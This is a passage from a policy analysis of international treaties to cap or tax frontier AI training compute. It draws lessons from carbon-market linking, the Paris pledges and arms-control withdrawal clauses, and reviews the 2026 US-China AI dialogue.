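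The same charge would still be harder for companies in poorer countries to afford. The parties could set lower rates for them, as Parry and colleagues propose for carbon, but the United States would be unlikely to accept a lower rate for China. If the levy applied only to compute beyond 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run, most poor countries would not need a lower rate, because their developers' training runs are all far smaller.

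## Should states link national rules or start with one treaty?

States could begin by linking the AI laws they already have, but these laws mostly require developers to test, report and publish, so linking them would not limit training. A limit needs a treaty. Because few states can train the largest models, the United States and China could start one by themselves. So far they have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but none of the published terms limits AI development.

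### How carbon markets link

Linking means connecting separate national regimes, either by trading permits between them or by recognizing each other's rules and audits. For example, two governments can link their carbon markets by letting companies use permits from either one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies in country A must cut 40 million tons of emissions, and the last ton costs them $80. Companies in country B must cut 20 million tons, and the last ton costs them $20. If the governments link the two markets, A's companies buy permits from B's, which lowers the price in A and raises it in B until the two are equal. If the cost of each additional ton rises in a straight line from zero, the prices meet at $40. A's companies then cut 20 million tons and buy 20 million permits, while B's companies cut 40 million tons. The total cut is still 60 million tons, but it costs $1.2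 billion instead of $1.8 billion.

Now suppose B's government had issued 30 million too many permits. Without a link, B's permits would be worthless and 10 million of them would go unused, while A's companies would still cut 40 million tons. With a link, A's companies would buy B's spare permits. The price would fall to $20 in both countries, and the total cut would fall from 40 million tons to 30 million. A's policy would be weaker even though A had changed none of its own rules. Kyoto's surplus allowances posed the same threat to every country that traded with Russia and Ukraine.

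California and Quebec linked their carbon markets in 2014. They hold joint auctions with a minimum price, which limits how far a surplus in one market can push down the price in both. Ontario joined in January 2018, but a new provincial government cancelled its market within months, and California and Quebec had to block transfers from Ontario's accounts.

Switzerland and the European Union spent most of a decade negotiating an agreement to link their carbon markets, which took effect in 2020. The Swiss market is much smaller, so Swiss companies in effect now pay the EU's price, and Switzerland had to include aviation as the EU does. The EU and the United Kingdom agreed in May 2025 to work toward a similar link. It could exempt each side's exporters from the other's carbon border charge, so both governments have a practical reason to keep their rules similar.

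All these partners trade closely and had similar markets before linking them. The United States and China have different AI laws and little trust in each other's regulators.

### What the Paris pledges achieved

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the best-known agreement built from national policies. Each country writes its own climate pledge and is supposed to submit a more ambitious one every five years. No other country has to approve the pledge, and there is no penalty for missing it.

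The pledges have tightened, but slowly. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that warming this century would reach 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully kept their pledges, down from 2.6–2.8°C in its estimate a year earlier. Changes in method accounted for about 0.1°C of the improvement, and the programme expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. New pledges were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

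The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and no other country has followed. An agreement made of separate pledges can survive the loss of a large member because the other pledges do not depend on that member's. But separate pledges also remove Weitzman's countervailing force. In the earlier ten-state example, a state that writes its own pledge will choose 1 unit of restraint, the same as it would choose without an agreement.

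### What could AI regulators link?

No government issues permits for compute, so AI regulators have no permits to trade. States could still agree on which models to regulate, accept each other's audits, or certify each other's regulators.

A shared threshold would be the easiest place to start. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP in both California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws reserve their strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above the European threshold but below the American one, while Grok 4 is above both.

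Even with one threshold, the laws would require different things. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. A common reporting form and deadline would save companies work and give regulators comparable information. But none of the three laws forbids a training run because of its size, so a common threshold would only determine who has to report.

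Mutual recognition of audits would go further by letting a developer whose model passed an audit in one country sell it in the others without another. Christoph would connect permit systems this way, but mutual recognition can spread flaws, as carbon markets do. Suppose auditors in country A catch 90% of dangerous models and auditors in country B catch 50%. If 20 developers each submit a dangerous model to A's auditors, two models pass. If A accepts B's audits and all 20 developers go to B instead, ten dangerous models reach A's market.

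Minimum standards for auditors would reduce this problem, but nobody yet knows how to write good ones. Scholefield and colleagues point out that slightly rewording a test can greatly change how a model performs, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can currently certify a system as safe. Governments could also disagree about what a result means. A model that answers hard biology questions cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon, so one regulator might approve it and another might not.

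Scholefield and colleagues would therefore combine several kinds of audit, covering the model and the developer's management and information security. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network could build on institutes that already exist in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and several other places. But pausing a company's work in another country goes well beyond recognizing audits, so governments would probably have to grant that power by treaty. The network could also do little about Chinese developers unless China took part.

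Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 to certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models. An international organization would set minimum standards and check whether each state had adequate laws and enforced them. In civil aviation, a United Nations agency similarly audits how well governments oversee their airlines. States could enforce certification by refusing to buy products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, or by refusing to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips.

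This plan avoids some of the weaknesses of mutual recognition. A jurisdiction with careless auditors would lose its certificate and therefore its access to markets and chips. Inspectors could also spend most of their time examining the regulator and less examining each company's secrets. However, someone would have to judge the United States and China, and refusing either of them a certificate would take great political courage. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory could train a dangerous model in a certified country.

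### How many states does a treaty need?

Supporters of starting with a treaty usually argue that a cap protects little until every capable state has joined. If one state outside the agreement can still build the system that everyone fears, restraining the others only delays its arrival.

This is less of an obstacle for AI than it was for carbon, because so few states matter at first. The United States and China could begin alone and use their lead over other countries to bring in more members. Scher and colleagues put that lead at a couple of years. Finke considers a larger founding group of China and the members of NATO. That group would include more of the countries that supply chipmaking machines but would take longer to assemble.

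A partial cap can also be useful. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which makes the total risk about 9.6%. A cap that stopped five of them from training dangerous models would lower it to 4.9%. The all-or-nothing argument applies when the remaining developers are almost certain to cause the catastrophe, or when they expand to replace the ones that stopped.

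A levy might seem better suited to gradual growth, since each new member reduces compute use a little further. In the ten-state example, suppose some states form a group and choose the common levy that suits them best, while each outsider restrains itself by 1 unit for its own benefit. With no group, every state gains 9.5.

| Members | Best levy for the group | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider |
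|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – |

Two states do better together than alone, and the levy can rise as others join. But the group stops growing early. Once it has two members, a third state gets 11.5 whether it joins or stays out. A fourth gets 14 if it joins and 15.5 if it doesn't. To attract more states, members would have to offer something extra, such as access to chips, or penalize outsiders through trade.

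The table would be the same for a per-run ceiling if each state had one developer that would otherwise use 20 units of compute. Two members would set the ceiling at 18 units, and ten would set it at 10. States can therefore take small steps under either rule if each unit of compute adds the same harm. But if only the largest runs are dangerous, a small levy that every developer can afford achieves little, no matter how many states adopt it.

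The levy does have one advantage for the first members, whose developers can pay and continue their projects. This means the founding governments risk less of their lead while other states decide whether to join. A strict ceiling would stop their largest projects at once. A levy agreement could therefore be easier to found, but only because it restricts the founders less. They could get a similar result by setting a high ceiling and promising to lower it once certain states had joined.

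### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have started with communication. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The White House did not define what counts as an incident for the US-China incident channel, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The channel could matter most when an AI agent causes damage that looks like an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche notes that if agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the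 other that it had not ordered the attack.

Even this modest step depends on national rules. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their leading AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need a common threshold for notifying each other of incidents. The incident rules in California and New York could provide some of the American reporting, although those reports go to state officials, not to the federal government, which would run the channel.

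Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it leads China by at least a year. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A president who believes the lead is larger than that will see less to gain from a common limit.

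In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected that the United States and China would next share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that "our interests will not always coincide." Shared testing methods would help the two countries recognize each other's audits, but he did not propose that either country act on the other's results.

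Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported after the meeting would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how powerful a model anyone may train.

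BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on basic safety rules in Shenzhen, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention any. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The two governments planned another meeting for the G20 summit in Miami in December.

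Experts mostly agree that this is unlikely to go far. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official quoted earlier, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks talks could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. If the governments later wanted a treaty, they would at least have officials who knew each other and some experience of exchanging sensitive information.

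### How would the parties adjust the rules?

Any number in an AI agreement will soon be out of date. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Heim and Koessler to review compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. Treaty amendments take far longer, because national parliaments usually have to approve them. National laws avoid this delay by letting officials change the number. The EU AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission update its threshold.

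States could give an international body the same power within agreed limits. They could also write the adjustment into the agreement, so that the ceiling falls or the levy rises by a fixed percentage each year unless the parties vote to stop it. Suppose instead that every change requires unanimity, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the rate cited earlier. If one party blocks a lower ceiling for three years, developers can stay under the original ceiling and build models that would have taken 27 times as much compute when the parties set it. With automatic adjustment, that party would have to persuade the others to stop the reduction.

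An automatic rule could also be wrong, because algorithms might improve faster or slower than expected or a lower ceiling might begin to restrict harmless research. A small mistake in a levy would make some projects slightly too cheap or too expensive, but a ceiling that is slightly too low would stop some projects completely. Governments may therefore be more reluctant to let a formula set a ceiling than a levy.

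### When should the limits end?

Most supporters of a cap want to relax it once AI is safe enough, but few say how to tell when it is. Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements (counting the ozone treaties as one) and found that none specified when its goal would be achieved and the whole treaty could end. Their exit clauses mainly cover individual states that want to leave early.

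Finke thinks a condition for relaxing the limits should above all reflect the danger, but should also leave states some control over their own affairs, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. An expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies that expect the limit to lapse could spend the time preparing to train much larger models. Waiting until AI causes no more accidents sounds more sensible, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one on purpose. Even if models below the ceiling behaved well, larger ones might not.

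Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition for easing a compute ceiling. The parties could ask a council of experts whether researchers can explain a model's outputs or make it resist misuse. But governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts, and some would resent a council that could keep their companies under the ceiling.

Finke therefore proposes to set the limits first and decide later how to relax them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would draft the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

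The ozone treaties are a partial precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research without requiring cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke proposes reversing part of this order because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. States would accept the limits immediately and postpone only the decision on when to lift them.

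The plan leaves two problems. A state that wanted the agreement to end could reject every proposed condition and wait for the deadline. A fixed ceiling would also become less restrictive as algorithms improved. After five years of progress at the rate above, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about half the size of Grok 4's. The limit would have loosened substantially before the organization had finished defining when it was safe to relax it. To prevent this, the parties would need to lower the ceiling every year or restrict research into algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose.

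### How much notice should a departing state give?

Finke would let a state withdraw early, with four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances, such as a non-party acquiring enough chips to catch up with the members. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. A longer notice period could leave members bound to the ceiling while the non-party overtook them.

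Four months' notice is shorter than about 72% of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. But it is long enough for a departing state to prepare a very large training run and start it as soon as its withdrawal takes effect. The other parties would have the same four months to prepare, but they would have to stay below the ceiling unless the agreement released them too. A clause that suspends the ceiling for everyone once a major state leaves would protect them, though it would also let one government end the whole agreement.

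If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without such a clause usually does not permit a state to leave on its own. But a legal ban may not stop a powerful state from leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many governments still do not recognize the withdrawal, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons anyway.

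A state's departure from a levy would usually have less sudden effects than its departure from a strict compute cap. Compute would become cheaper for the departing state's developers, but the levy would already have allowed developers in every member state to train large models. The other members could keep their levy for a while, lower it, or collect the missing charge from the departing state's companies where they had the power to. If a state left a strict cap, the other members would have to decide within weeks whether to train forbidden models themselves.
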